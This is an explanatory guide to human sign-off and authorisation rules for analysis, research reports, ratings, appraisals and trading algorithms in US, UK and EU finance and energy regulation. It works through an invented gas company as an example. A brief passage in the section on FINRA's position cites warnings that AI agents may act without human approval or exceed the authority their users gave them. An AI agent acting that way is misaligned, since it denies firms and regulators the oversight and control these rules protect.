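# Human approval requirements for algorithmic analysis in finance and energy

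## What a human approval requirement is and how to tell whether one applies

A human approval requirement is a rule under which an identifiable person must approve, certify or take responsibility for an analysis, or for the model that produced it. Finance and energy have many such rules. In the United States, a brokerage firm generally may not send advertising to the public until a qualified supervisor has approved it, and engineers put a personal seal on certain studies before anyone builds from them. In Britain, an investment firm needs a designated person's authorisation before it deploys a trading algorithm. Regulators wrote most of these rules before AI systems could draft a research note or plan a series of trades.

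A *model* is a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates using statistical, economic, physical or machine-learned relationships. Regulators sometimes use the word more narrowly. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US banking agencies jointly issued in April, limits it to complex methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. A simulation of gas flowing through a pipeline is a model in the ordinary sense but probably not under this guidance, so the definition in each rule needs checking.

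In *validation*, people able to challenge a model's developers test whether the model is sound and performs as intended. *Sign-off* is a recorded act by which an identifiable person approves, certifies or takes responsibility for an analysis or a model. A manager may sign off a model that nobody has tested, and a model that passes validation may still lack authorisation for use.

*Generative AI* produces text, code, images or other content. *Agentic AI* plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with limited human direction. The agencies left both out of the April guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving", and told banks to choose suitable controls through their own governance. The *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) from the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of US financial regulators, reports that the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads one of the three agencies,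 repeated the exclusion at an FSOC meeting in May.

### Why regulators attach a person to a model's output

Lawmakers who put a human into an automated process rarely explain what they want the human to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of American law, lists nine possible reasons for involving a human. Some, such as preserving jobs, matter little here, but expertise matters a good deal because a person may catch a plain error or notice that a generally correct result is wrong in a particular case. For example, a gas forecast built on past winters will miss a pipeline closure that the trading desk heard about this morning.

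Accountability is a separate reason for requiring human approval. When an analysis causes loss, a regulator or a court wants someone to whom it can assign liability or blame. An engineer who could lose her licence over a bad study has a motive to refuse to sign it. Investigators can also ask her afterwards what she checked and which warnings she saw, though Crootof and colleagues concede that scholars dispute how far people's stated reasons are after-the-fact rationalisations.

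These reasons can conflict, because a person may be easy to blame but unable to improve the result. In 2017 the American destroyer *John McCain* collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The display showing which station controlled the steering used such small type that neither helmsman noticed that the wrong station had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same navigation system to its destroyers. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns of the same "scapegoating" in AI systems, where the causes of failure often lie outside the human's control. Neither the account of the collision nor the paper measures how often a signature prevents an error in finance or energy, but they do establish that a name on a form is poor evidence that anyone with the power to correct the analysis looked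 at it.

### Five duties that often go by the same name

People use "approval" and "human oversight" loosely for at least five duties, so a record that shows one duty was met may be no evidence that the others were.

**Approving each output.** A person reviews each report, advertisement or study and approves its release. For example, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* requires a registered principal to approve each advertisement to retail investors before use, subject to exceptions. A registered principal is someone who has qualified with FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, to supervise a firm's business.

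**Authorising a model's deployment.** No one could read every order that a fast trading algorithm sends, though Crootof and colleagues remark that the US securities regulator could in theory require human sign-off on every trade, and that the lack of such a rule is a policy choice. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, instead requires a designated person to authorise an algorithm's deployment and any substantial update. The algorithm may then send thousands of orders without anyone approving them individually. The person who authorises it has to judge its future behaviour from tests, which is harder than judging a finished document.

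**Certifying that a statement is true** differs from approving because the certifier vouches for the content herself, to the best of her knowledge, rather than giving permission. For example, the chief executive and the finance chief of a US listed company must certify its periodic financial reports. A certifier may face a penalty for a knowingly false certificate even if the firm followed all its procedures.

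A senior manager in UK financial regulation is an individual whom the regulator has approved and who is personally accountable for a whole area of a firm, such as its trading. She may never see a given forecast or algorithm, but after a failure the regulator asks whether she took reasonable steps to run the area properly. Firms sometimes try to meet this duty with an organisation chart. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason why that is not enough: responsibility should lead back to a human who understood the system and could influence it, and the manager named on a chart may have done neither.

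**Authority to intervene during operation.** A certified system operator, who holds the credential required to run the North American bulk power system in real time, can act when grid conditions turn dangerous, whatever a model recommends. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is similar. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads it as requiring a human who can override the system, but not one who is present at all times.

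People most often confuse approval of each output with authority to intervene. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Key terms*, a glossary for the Australian government, distinguishes "human-in-the-loop", where a person reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision, from "human-on-the-loop", where the system runs by itself under a person's supervision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) gives a sharper test, which is whether the decision would go ahead if the human did nothing. If not, the human is a necessary link; otherwise, the human's role depends on whether they can actually step in. A person can be a necessary link without providing any oversight, as when a clerk clicks "accept" on every result.

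The first of these roles is hardest to maintain with agentic AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the design of these systems makes it impossible for a human to approve every action once an agent plans and acts across a long task. Financial firms reported a similar difficulty in an earlier FSOC *AI Roundtable Readout*, dated 7 April 2026. Although a human cannot approve every action, a firm can still require approval for selected ones, for example by making an agent stop before it places an order above a set value. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining approval at the start, monitoring throughout, and a person in the loop where the stakes are high.

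All five duties fall on people inside the firm or on professionals it engages. *Regulator approval*, by contrast, is permission from a public authority to use a model. For example, a bank needs its supervisor's permission to calculate its capital requirement with its own model instead of the standard formula, and an internal signature is no substitute. Sending a document to a regulator also doesn't remove the need for sign-off. At a US brokerage firm, a principal must approve an advertisement before the firm files it with FINRA for review.

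### Whether the duty falls on an individual, a role or a firm

A rule may place its duty on a named individual, on anyone who holds a certain qualification, or on the firm. The UK regulator approves a senior manager as a named individual, so a colleague with the same training cannot simply step in. FINRA's advertising rule requires approval from a suitably qualified principal, and any such principal at the firm can give it. The firm must then record the name of the principal who approved the item and the date.

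Firms also have duties of their own. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) repeats that firms are responsible for their communications whether a human or an AI system generated them. A principal's approval therefore does not relieve the firm of responsibility, and neither the firm nor the principal is excused because a model wrote the communication.

### Five questions to ask about an analysis

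Someone with an analysis in hand can find out which duty applies, if any, by asking five questions.

1. Who will rely on it?
2. Does a rule attach to the output, the model or the decision?
3. Must the person who signs hold a licence?
4. Must approval come before use?
5. Is the rule binding, or only guidance?

The first question is who will rely on the analysis, because the audience often determines whether it needs approval. At a FINRA member firm, a principal must approve market commentary in advance if it promotes a product to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. If the same commentary goes only to institutions, the firm may instead follow its own written review procedures. A note that stays on the trading desk may need no sign-off.

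Checking whether a rule applies to an output, a model or a decision helps a firm avoid getting the wrong sign-off. A firm can have extensive records of the testing and authorisation of its forecasting model and still lack approval for a report it has sent out. Rules on outputs require approval or certification, and rules on models require authorisation. Rules on decisions may require that a person take part in the decision or have the power to reverse it.

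Sometimes an approver must hold a licence that matches the subject. According to FINRA's answers to frequently asked questions, a principal qualified only for investment company and variable insurance products cannot approve retail material about a business development company, an investment vehicle that looks much like a fund but lacks the same registration. The regulation on trading algorithms is looser. Its article on authorisation requires only that senior management designate the person, and sets no examination.

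A *pre-use approval* is a sign-off that must come before publication or use, so signing later cannot fix a missed one. Other checks have more flexible timing. The Federal Reserve guidance generally expects validation before a model's first use, but accepts that a bank with an urgent business need may use the model first if it limits the model or monitors it more closely. A material change, one large enough to call for new testing or approval, can trigger these requirements again.

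Approval requirements also differ in legal force. Breaching a binding rule exposes the firm or person to a penalty, while guidance describes what a regulator considers good practice. The April banking guidance explicitly sets no enforceable standards, and failure to follow it will not by itself bring supervisory criticism. Under a footnote, however, the agencies may still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that stem from poor management of models. The footnote does not require a loss before they act, so a bank that does not follow the guidance still needs its own sound way to manage its models.

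Nonbinding documents can also matter indirectly. The U.S. Treasury has announced an AI Lexicon, a set of common definitions for the financial sector. The law firm ZwillGen stresses that the Lexicon is optional and does not determine how any law is interpreted, but expects people to cite it as evidence of reasonable governance. Contracts can also turn guidance into an obligation, for instance when a lender requires a signed validation report.

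Whether a requirement applies also depends on whether the rule is in force yet. In a July 2026 notice, FINRA requested comment on a proposal to let firms use written, risk-based procedures to decide which retail communications need approval before use. According to Mondaq's *FINRA Proposes Risk-Based Overhaul Of Rule 2210 Communications Review*, any change would need a separate filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission and its approval, and the existing requirement stands in the meantime. The AI Act is already law, but its duties for many high-risk systems do not begin until 2 December 2027 because the EU postponed them.

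### The test applied to one company

Calder Gas and Power is an invented company that sells gas swaps in Houston and is registered there as a swap dealer. The swaps are contracts that let industrial customers fix the price they pay for gas. Calder's London subsidiary is an authorised investment firm and trades gas futures. Calder also operates a gas-fired power station in Texas.

Each month, Calder emails its customers a price forecast produced by a model, hoping to sell them swaps. FINRA's advertising rule does not apply because Calder is not a brokerage firm. But as a swap dealer, Calder belongs to the National Futures Association, the self-regulator of the US derivatives industry. The National Law Review describes a notice in which the association requires appropriate supervisory staff to review and approve swap dealers' marketing materials, including standardised reports used to solicit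 counterparties. According to the law firm Steptoe, general material needs this approval before its first use. Calder's supervisory staff must therefore approve the forecast. This duty applies because Calder uses the forecast to solicit customers, and would not apply if the forecast went only to Calder's own traders.

Calder's London subsidiary wants a program that buys and sells gas futures on its own. The program's behaviour will affect both Calder and the market it trades in. The rule applies to the algorithm and is binding, so a person designated by senior management must authorise the algorithm before the subsidiary deploys it. If the program only ranked possible trades for a human who then placed the orders, this requirement would not apply, because it covers only algorithms that lead to order execution. Calder's lawyers should also check the UK regulators' websites, because the government's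 online copy of the regulation does not show amendments those regulators have made.

Calder's plant manager wants to run a boiler at higher pressure and commissions a study, based on a physical model, of whether the pipework can take it. The plant's staff will rely on the answer for their safety. Where state licensing law covers the work, a licensed engineer must seal the study before Calder uses it. The engineer must have had *responsible charge*, meaning direct control and professional knowledge of the work. Sealing the study is approval of an output, but it is also partly a certificate, because the engineer vouches for her own part in the study. The duty is binding and personal to her.

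Finally, suppose the model behind the client forecast also supplies prices to the trading algorithm, and Calder's analysts rebuild it. A supervisor approves the next standardised report emailed to customers, as before. In London, the rebuilt model may count as a substantial update to the algorithm. If it does, the designated person must authorise the algorithm again before it trades.

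## Financial analysis that a named person must approve or sign

Most financial documents that need a named person's approval are ones that outsiders rely on, such as advertisements, share recommendations, credit ratings and audited accounts. The signature means something different on each. A principal at a brokerage firm approves an advertisement for publication, a research analyst confirms that she believes her recommendation, and an auditor gives an opinion on figures someone else prepared. Most of these rules predate generative AI, and most apply the same way whether a person or a model wrote the draft.

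### Retail communications

Under FINRA's Rule 2210, a communication sent to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days is a *retail communication*, which a principal must approve before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. Communications sent to 25 or fewer are *correspondence* and do not need advance approval.

A principal qualifies by passing an examination for the kind of business she supervises, such as the Series 24 for general securities. When she approves an item, she is deciding that it meets the rule's content standards, which require it to be fair and balanced and to contain no false, exaggerated, unwarranted, promissory or misleading claim. She doesn't have to certify that each figure is correct. But if a model produced a chart comparing several funds and she doesn't know where the inputs came from, she can't judge whether the chart is misleading.

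The rule exempts posts on an online interactive forum, and material that neither makes a recommendation nor promotes the firm's products or services. Firms may supervise both as they do correspondence. These distinctions are hard to apply to AI. A chatbot's answer to one customer is correspondence, but if the chatbot gives much the same answer to thirty customers in a month, the firm may have sent a retail communication that no principal approved. Whether the answer amounted to a recommendation may depend on how the customer phrased the question.

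The duty still applies when outsiders do the writing. In March 2024 FINRA fined the online broker M1 Finance $850,000 over a programme in which social media influencers promoted the firm. M1 had not reviewed or approved their posts before use. The firm settled without admitting or denying the charges.

### Research reports

A research report at a US brokerage firm needs two sign-offs, including approval by a registered principal or a *supervisory analyst* before publication. A supervisory analyst has passed FINRA's Series 16 examination, which covers research rules and securities analysis.

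The analyst responsible for the report must also certify it under Regulation AC ("Analyst Certification"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2003 after investigators found analysts privately disparaging shares they were recommending to the public. The analyst must attest in the report itself that all the views in it accurately reflect her personal views about the securities and companies it covers. She must also state whether any part of her pay was, is or will be related to her specific recommendations or views. If so, she must disclose the source, amount and purpose of the payment, and that it may influence her recommendation.

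For public appearances, such as a television interview, the firm must obtain a similar written statement from the analyst within 30 days of the end of the quarter.

The certification matters more because research reports can include forecasts that are generally banned in advertising. Legal 500's *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns In Private Fund Marketing* (2026) explains that Rule 2210 has long banned projections of investment performance, with an exception for price targets in research reports. A reader who acts on a price target relies heavily on the analyst's sincerity.

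### Can an analyst certify a report that generative AI drafted?

Suppose an analyst covers pipeline companies. She gives a generative AI system one company's latest accounts and her own spreadsheet, and the system returns a twelve-page report with a "buy" recommendation and a $48 price target. Can she certify that the report reflects her personal views?

Under the wording of Regulation AC, an analyst can certify a report that AI drafted, as long as the views in it are her own. People often form views by reading somebody else's draft, and a senior analyst does nothing improper when she certifies a report that her junior wrote.

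The certification is true if she has read the whole report before the firm publishes it and holds every view in it. The word "all" in the regulation makes this demanding. If page nine describes a rival company as overvalued and she has no opinion about the rival, she must form one or delete the sentence.

The certification is false if she thinks the shares are worth $40 and lets $48 stand because the deadline is close. It is also false if she signs without reading, since she can't hold views she doesn't know are there. A less obvious risk is that a colleague reruns the system after she signs, perhaps to shorten the text, and the new version contains a judgement she never saw.

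It is harder to say what follows if she reads the draft and agrees with it but can't explain how the system arrived at $48. Her certification is probably true if she sincerely believes the target, because the SEC wrote the regulation to deal with insincerity, though her belief may be closer to trust in the software than to a view about the company. She still shouldn't publish the target, because without an explanation she can't meet the standard in FINRA's separate rule on research, Rule 2241. That rule requires firms to have procedures reasonably designed to ensure that a price target has a reasonable basis and comes with a clear explanation of the valuation method.

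An analyst's certification can also be true even if the report is bad. If the system generates a made-up revenue figure and the analyst misses it, her certified opinion of the shares may still be sincere. The firm, however, may have broken Rule 2241, which requires procedures designed to ensure that purported facts come from reliable information.

Regulation AC defines a research analyst as a natural person who is primarily responsible for preparing a report's content. If a system chooses the companies, writes the reports and publishes them without anyone shaping the result, it is unclear whether anyone fits that definition. A firm would be unwise to rely on the argument that such reports need no certification because the regulation covers reports "prepared by a research analyst". That argument would exempt the reports with the least human judgement. It is safer to give one analyst real control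 over the content, including the power to stop publication.

Because the analyst is certifying her own views, she should keep evidence of what they were. She could record her rating and price target before she opens the draft, then keep her edits and the exact version she signed. If her recorded target was $40 and the published one is $48, she will need to explain what changed her mind. There may be a good reason, such as a new contract she had overlooked.

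### Credit ratings

The EU's Regulation 1060/2009 requires a rating agency to publish, with each rating, the name and job title of the lead analyst and the name and position of the person primarily responsible for approving the rating. The regulation does not require either person to pass an examination, but the agency must ensure that its analysts have appropriate knowledge and experience. The regulation also limits how long they can work on the same company, generally to four years for a lead analyst and seven for a person who approves ratings.

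In the United States, SEC Rule 17g-7 requires a registered credit rating agency to attach a form with a signed statement to each rating action it publishes, such as a new rating or a downgrade. In the statement, a person within the agency accepts responsibility for the action and attests that, to the best of their knowledge, no other business activity influenced the rating, it was based solely on the merits of what was being rated, and it was an independent evaluation of credit risk. A companion rule, 17g-9, requires at least one person with three years' experience in credit analysis to take part in determining each rating.

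The American signer therefore makes a claim that could be false, while the European rule mainly ensures that investors know who was responsible. Neither rule requires anyone to state that the model behind the rating was sound. An analyst could honestly sign the American form for a rating produced by a badly built model, provided that no commercial pressure affected the rating and she believed it was an independent evaluation.

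European law also distinguishes a rating from a *credit score*, which comes only from a pre-established statistical system or model, without substantial input from an analyst on the particular case. The regulation does not cover credit scores for consumer, commercial or industrial obligations, so these scores need no named analyst. Removing analysts from the process may therefore change which rules apply to the product, and an agency should check this before it stops naming them.

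### Actuarial opinions and audit reports

Insurers use models to estimate the reserves they need to pay future claims. In the United States, a property and casualty insurer must file a signed actuarial opinion on its reserves with its annual statement, which is normally due on 1 March. The insurer's board appoints the actuary, who must hold an accepted professional designation and meet the profession's qualification standards. The actuary states whether the reserves are a reasonable, deficient or excessive provision for unpaid claims, but may qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

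In the United States, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 also covers models that the actuary did not build. An actuary who relies on one should make a reasonable attempt to understand its purpose, general operation, main sensitivities and limitations, and should disclose how far she relied on it. This is more specific than anything in Rule 2210 or Regulation AC. An actuary who uses a vendor's machine-learning system to project claims can't sign the result without making that attempt, though she doesn't need to understand every line of code.

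In Britain, when a firm audits a company, the Companies Act 2006 requires the *senior statutory auditor* to sign the report in their own name on the firm's behalf. The signer must be eligible for appointment as the company's auditor. Under the Act, however, being named in this way does not expose them to any civil liability they would not otherwise have had.

In the United States, the audit report on a listed company carries the audit firm's signature, and the firm names the lead partner on a separate public form. The firm must not let its client use the report until a second reviewer, who may be another partner, has evaluated the audit team's main judgements and approved the report's release. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, an error large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Software may test every entry in a ledger, but the auditor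 still has to decide whether those tests are enough to support the opinion.

### Property appraisals and automated valuations

When an American bank lends against property, federal rules may require an appraisal by a state-licensed or state-certified appraiser. Under the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice, the appraiser signs a certification that, to the best of her knowledge and belief, her statements of fact are true and the conclusions are her "personal, impartial, and unbiased" professional opinions. She must also disclose whether she inspected the property and name anyone who gave her significant help with the appraisal.

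An *automated valuation model* (AVM) estimates a property's value from data such as recent sales nearby. An appraiser may use one, but its output is not an appraisal until she has formed and signed her own opinion. She faces a similar difficulty to a research analyst with an AI draft, but she also certifies facts, so she is less able to defend a factual error as an honest mistake.

Often no appraiser is involved, because the rules exempt transactions at or below certain values. Banking agencies set the residential threshold at $400,000 in 2019. The threshold for commercial property is $500,000, rising to $1 million for business loans that the borrower will repay mainly from sources other than selling or renting out property. Larger or complex transactions may need a state-certified appraiser rather than a licensed one.

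For a loan, the threshold applies to the amount lent, not the property's value. The banking rule requires an appraiser if a buyer borrows $420,000 against a $600,000 house, but not if she borrows $380,000. The size of the loan is a poor guide to how difficult the valuation is. A model may be more reliable for an expensive flat in a block where a dozen similar flats sold last year than for a cheap farmhouse with no comparable sales.

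Below the threshold, the bank generally needs an *evaluation*, a simpler estimate that a competent employee or contractor can prepare without a licence, often with the help of an AVM. Under the agencies' guidelines, an evaluation should include the preparer's name and signature when a person performs it, wording that allows for an evaluation no person performed. But an automated figure alone may not be enough, because the evaluation should also reflect the property's actual condition.

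Since October 2025, lenders have also had to keep controls over the AVMs they use for decisions on mortgages secured by a borrower's main home. The controls must aim for a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect the data against manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, include random sample testing and comply with anti-discrimination law. The lender is responsible for these controls, and no individual has to sign each estimate.

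A loan below the banking threshold may still need an appraisal under other rules, such as those for high-priced mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, set their own requirements and waive appraisals for some loans. A lender should check all these rules before using a model instead of an appraisal.

The table sets out the main approvals and signatures.

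| Document | Rule | Person | What the person puts her name to | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail communication (US) | FINRA Rule 2210 | Registered principal with a suitable qualification | Permission to publish under the content standards | Before use or filing, whichever is earlier |
| Research report: approval (US) | FINRA Rule 2210 | Registered principal or supervisory analyst | Permission to publish | Before use or filing, whichever is earlier |
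| Research report: certification (US) | SEC Regulation AC | Analyst primarily responsible for the content | The views are her own; whether her pay relates to them | In the published report |
| Credit rating (EU) | Regulation 1060/2009 | Lead analyst and approver, both by name | Responsibility for the rating | In the published rating |
| Credit rating (US) | SEC Rule 17g-7 | Person responsible for the rating action | The rating is independent and rests on the merits | With the rating action |
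| Insurer's claims reserves (US) | State insurance rules | Appointed actuary | Opinion on whether the reserves are reasonable | Yearly, with the annual statement |
| Audit report (UK) | Companies Act 2006 | Senior statutory auditor, for the firm | Opinion on the accounts | When the audit is complete |
| Audit report (US listed company) | SEC and audit-board rules | Audit firm; a separate form names the partner | Opinion on the accounts | After a second reviewer approves release |
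| Property appraisal (US) | Federal appraisal rules | State-licensed or certified appraiser | Facts are true; the opinion of value is her own | Before the lending decision |
| Automated valuation (US) | Federal AVM rule | No individual signer | The lender must keep quality controls | Controls apply whenever the lender uses the AVM |

### FINRA's proposal to end universal pre-use approval

The requirement for retail communications is the most likely of these to change soon. Under FINRA's July 2026 proposal, Regulatory Notice 26-14, each firm would specify in its written procedures which categories of communications need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size and structure, and be reasonably designed to ensure that its communications meet the content standards.

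A firm that chose not to review everything beforehand would have to train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and monitor whether staff follow them. It would also have to keep evidence of this work and produce it when FINRA asks.

When writing its procedures, a firm would consider eight factors. The list is not exhaustive, and the notice gives no weights.

1. How complex the product is, and how well the firm or its staff know it.
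2. The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including paid contributors and endorsers.
3. Whether it makes a recommendation or promotes a product or service.
4. Whether the product comes from an affiliate or another third party.
5. Whether the firm appears to have tailored it to a particular audience or person.
6. Whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons.
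7. The medium and method of distribution.
8. Any history of problems that the firm or its regulators have found.

The content standards would not change, and firms would remain fully responsible for what they publish. A principal or supervisory analyst would still have to review research reports for retail investors before first use, an exception that Connors, Leon and colleagues (2026) single out in *FINRA Seeks to Modernize Rule 2210*, their summary for the law firm Holland & Knight. The analyst's certification under Regulation AC would also remain, because that regulation is an SEC rule and FINRA can't remove it.

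A principal would also still have to approve any communication before the firm files it with FINRA. Firms must file much of their fund advertising within ten business days of first use, so investors could see those advertisements before a principal approves them.

The notice also proposes a later filing deadline for advertisements that compare or rank funds using the firm's own rankings. Firms would file them within ten business days after use instead of before use. New firms must already file widely distributed retail material in advance for a year, and that year would start with their first filing instead of the day their membership took effect. FINRA would also drop several specific disclosures for communications that recommend securities, such as whether the author has a financial interest in them, and rely on the general requirement to be fair and balanced.

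### Arguments for and against the change

The main argument for the proposal is that it would let principals spend less time on harmless material and more on risky material. Sean Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal at the brokerage group Osaic, writes in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that in his experience the current rule often requires the same level of review for communications with very different risks. FINRA adds that AI can produce communications so quickly and in such volume that approving each one is difficult, and that social media has blurred the line between fixed posts, which need approval, and interactive ones, which don't.

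FINRA does not expect a material loss of investor protection. It may be right, but the notice offers little evidence. FINRA's figures on non-compliant filings come from communications that a principal should already have approved, so they can't show how firms would perform without that approval. Firms could keep universal approval, but those under the most pressure to publish quickly would have the strongest reason to drop it, and they don't necessarily have the best controls.

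Gupta (2026), in *Regulatory Notice 26-14, Proposed Changes to Modernize Rule 2210*, supports the change but thinks FINRA is debating the wrong question. He argues that when a generative model drafts ten thousand messages, reviewing any one of them is "theater", and that the firm should supervise the model. The firm would test the model before use for the errors that Rule 2210 forbids, monitor its live output and send high-risk messages to a person. People independent of the desk that uses the model would assess the model.

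Gupta is right that a sample of ten messages is weak evidence about a system that may fail on one message in a thousand. But he relies on the banking agencies' April 2026 guidance as a ready-made method, and that guidance expressly excludes generative AI. Firms could borrow its principles but would have to work out for themselves how to test a system whose output can change with small changes in the prompt.

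Other supporters worry that the new standard is vague. In *Jaime Arroyave Comment Regulatory Notice 26 14*, Arroyave draws on several years in compliance technology at a brokerage firm to object that FINRA never defines a baseline for "reasonably designed" procedures, so a firm may learn what FINRA wanted only when an examiner finds fault. The notice does leave practical questions open, including whether a firm must review every podcast episode to classify its risk or may rely on a sample. Connors and colleagues note that the current rule is convenient because a firm can meet the requirement by getting the approval. Under the proposal, it would have to defend the design of its whole system.

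Arroyave also distinguishes AI that writes communications from AI that reviews them. An AI reviewer becomes part of the firm's controls, so he wants firms to validate it, record which version assessed each message, track its errors and name a person accountable for it. The lack of these requirements seems to be the most important gap in the proposal, because a firm could replace a principal's approval with an untested automated check and still have records that look complete.

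Arroyave is less convincing when he argues that AI can't reliably interpret slang, sarcasm or traders' jargon, and that such messages should always go to a human. He gives examples, such as "we killed that trade", but no test results, and current language models may handle many of these phrases well. A firm could test this by giving the same messages to the model and to experienced principals and comparing their decisions. His other practical warning, that software can't review a message the firm failed to capture, applies however good the model is.

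The International Council for Derivative Trading, or ICFDT (2026), concentrates on the second factor, the preparer's qualifications. A supervisor can see whether an advertisement contains performance data, but not whether the influencer who made it knows anything about options. ICFDT therefore proposes giving more weight to qualifications that an independent body can confirm and withdraw. For AI-generated content, ICFDT wants the factor to apply to the person who validated the output or supervised that validation, and it wants the firm to record who that was. ICFDT sells credentials and acknowledges that it would benefit from a rule that favoured them. Its suggestion about records is still useful, because otherwise a firm might list the employee who typed the prompt as the preparer.

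State regulators appear to be more cautious. In September 2026, *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reported that a coalition of state regulators had urged FINRA to monitor more closely how brokers use social media and AI to communicate with the public.

### Where the proposal stands

The proposal is not yet in force. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA may still revise the proposal before seeking the SEC's approval. A firm that stops obtaining pre-use approval now is breaking the existing rule.

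Mondaq's *FINRA Opens The Door To Projected Returns* reports that on 15 October 2026 the SEC approved a separate amendment to Rule 2210, which lets brokers use projected performance and target returns in some communications, mainly with institutions and other sophisticated investors. The amendment concerns what a communication may contain and does not remove the requirement for a principal's approval. According to Legal 500, it was not yet operative in mid-November. A statement that "the SEC has approved the Rule 2210 changes" may refer only to this amendment.

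### FINRA's position on AI agents

An AI agent could research a product, draft messages to customers about it and send them without stopping for approval. FINRA's *GenAI*, the generative AI chapter of its 2026 oversight report, lists agents acting "without human validation and approval" as a risk. It also warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, and that a long chain of steps may be hard to trace afterwards.

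FINRA's report suggests that firms consider where to have a human in the loop, how to track what AI agents do and how to restrict their actions, but it does not specify which actions need a person's approval. For generative AI in general, FINRA mentions human review of outputs as one part of monitoring, along with logs of prompts and outputs and a record of the model version used.

The chapter creates no new rule. FINRA offers these points as matters that firms "may wish to consider" and repeats that its existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post on AI agents by Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, includes a more explicit disclaimer that it creates no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones and does not relieve firms of any current obligations.

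Existing rules settle some cases. If an agent writes a promotional email for 500 retail customers, the firm must make the agent wait for a principal's approval before sending it. If the agent summarises filings for the firm's own analysts, Rule 2210 does not require it to wait, though the firm may want it to. FINRA could not fairly fault a firm merely for omitting a control that the oversight report suggests, but it could ask whether the firm's supervision was reasonable without that control.

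## Who must authorise a bank model or a trading algorithm

The rule is clearest for trading algorithms. Under Article 5(2) of EU Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment or substantial update of a trading algorithm. US guidance on bank models is much less definite, and the EU's rule for energy traders does not mention an approver.

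The European Commission lets firms choose who authorises an algorithm, and Article 5 of RTS 6 doesn't bar the head of the desk that will profit from it. That would be a poor choice, because a trader whose bonus depends on an early launch can't refuse as easily as someone from risk control, helped by a programmer. RTS 6 separately requires firms to keep trading desks apart from risk control and compliance, and to give risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. The firm should also name a deputy, because the Commission wanted governance that doesn't depend on a single person.

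### One algorithm from first test to annual review

Before Calder's London subsidiary can deploy its program for trading gas futures, it needs a written method for developing and testing the program. The method must ensure that the program behaves as intended, follows the exchange's rules, does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working when markets are under stress. The subsidiary must run most of these tests in an environment separate from live trading. The exchange or a vendor may provide that environment, but the subsidiary remains fully responsible for the testing.

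A *conformance test* then checks that the program works properly with the exchange's order-matching system and reads the exchange's data correctly. A program can pass this test and still buy gas at absurd prices, so the designated person should not accept a conformance certificate as evidence that the trading strategy is safe.

She then authorises deployment. Before the program goes live, the subsidiary must limit the number of instruments the program trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the number of exchanges it uses. The Commission's recitals call for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage. Calder might start with one contract month on one exchange and a maximum order of ten lots.

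After a mistaken order at Citigroup set off the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, examined the problem of traders overriding limits on their orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes a *hard block*, which stops an order, from a *soft block*, which warns the trader but lets her continue. Firms must have hard blocks, and traders should not be able to override them, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limits thoroughly. Risk management and compliance should take part in any change to those limits.

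Once the program is live, both the trader in charge of it and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. ESMA does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders. It also does not accept the IT department as the independent monitor, because IT staff lack the power to challenge a trader. The subsidiary must also be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately.

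Every year the risk management function validates the firm's algorithms and their governance, and writes a report. Internal audit, if the firm has one, audits the report, and senior management approves it. This approval does not retroactively authorise an algorithm that a desk launched without permission. ESMA expects firms to state whether they comply with each article of RTS 6, and the Dutch market regulator, AFM, provides a template laid out that way.

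The annual review includes stress tests at twice the firm's highest message count and twice its highest trading volume of the previous six months. If Calder received 300,000 messages on its busiest day, it would test with 600,000. But RTS 6 doesn't specify whether to measure the peak by the day or by the second, and a system that handles 600,000 messages spread over a day may fail if 60,000 of them arrive at once. Calder should use the harder test or record why it didn't.

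### What counts as a substantial update

RTS 6 requires new authorisation for a "substantial update", and elsewhere refers to a "material update" and a "material change". It defines none of these terms. ESMA uses "material change" and "substantial update" interchangeably to mean "any modification that may alter the behaviour, risk profile, or compliance posture" of an algorithm, system or strategy. Firms must retest the algorithm after such a change, and must timestamp, approve and record the change.

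The word "may" makes this definition very wide. Almost any edit to working code could alter how the code behaves, so a firm that took the definition literally would need authorisation for nearly every edit. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a note on the briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, also calls the definition broad.

ESMA's list of examples is more useful. It suggests that firms consider retesting when they change any of the following:

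- how the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity
- the types of order it sends, or how it splits and routes them
- the instruments, exchanges or asset classes it trades
- its risk limits, alerts or emergency stop
- an outside provider, a data feed or the trading system around it
- a machine-learning component, including by retraining it

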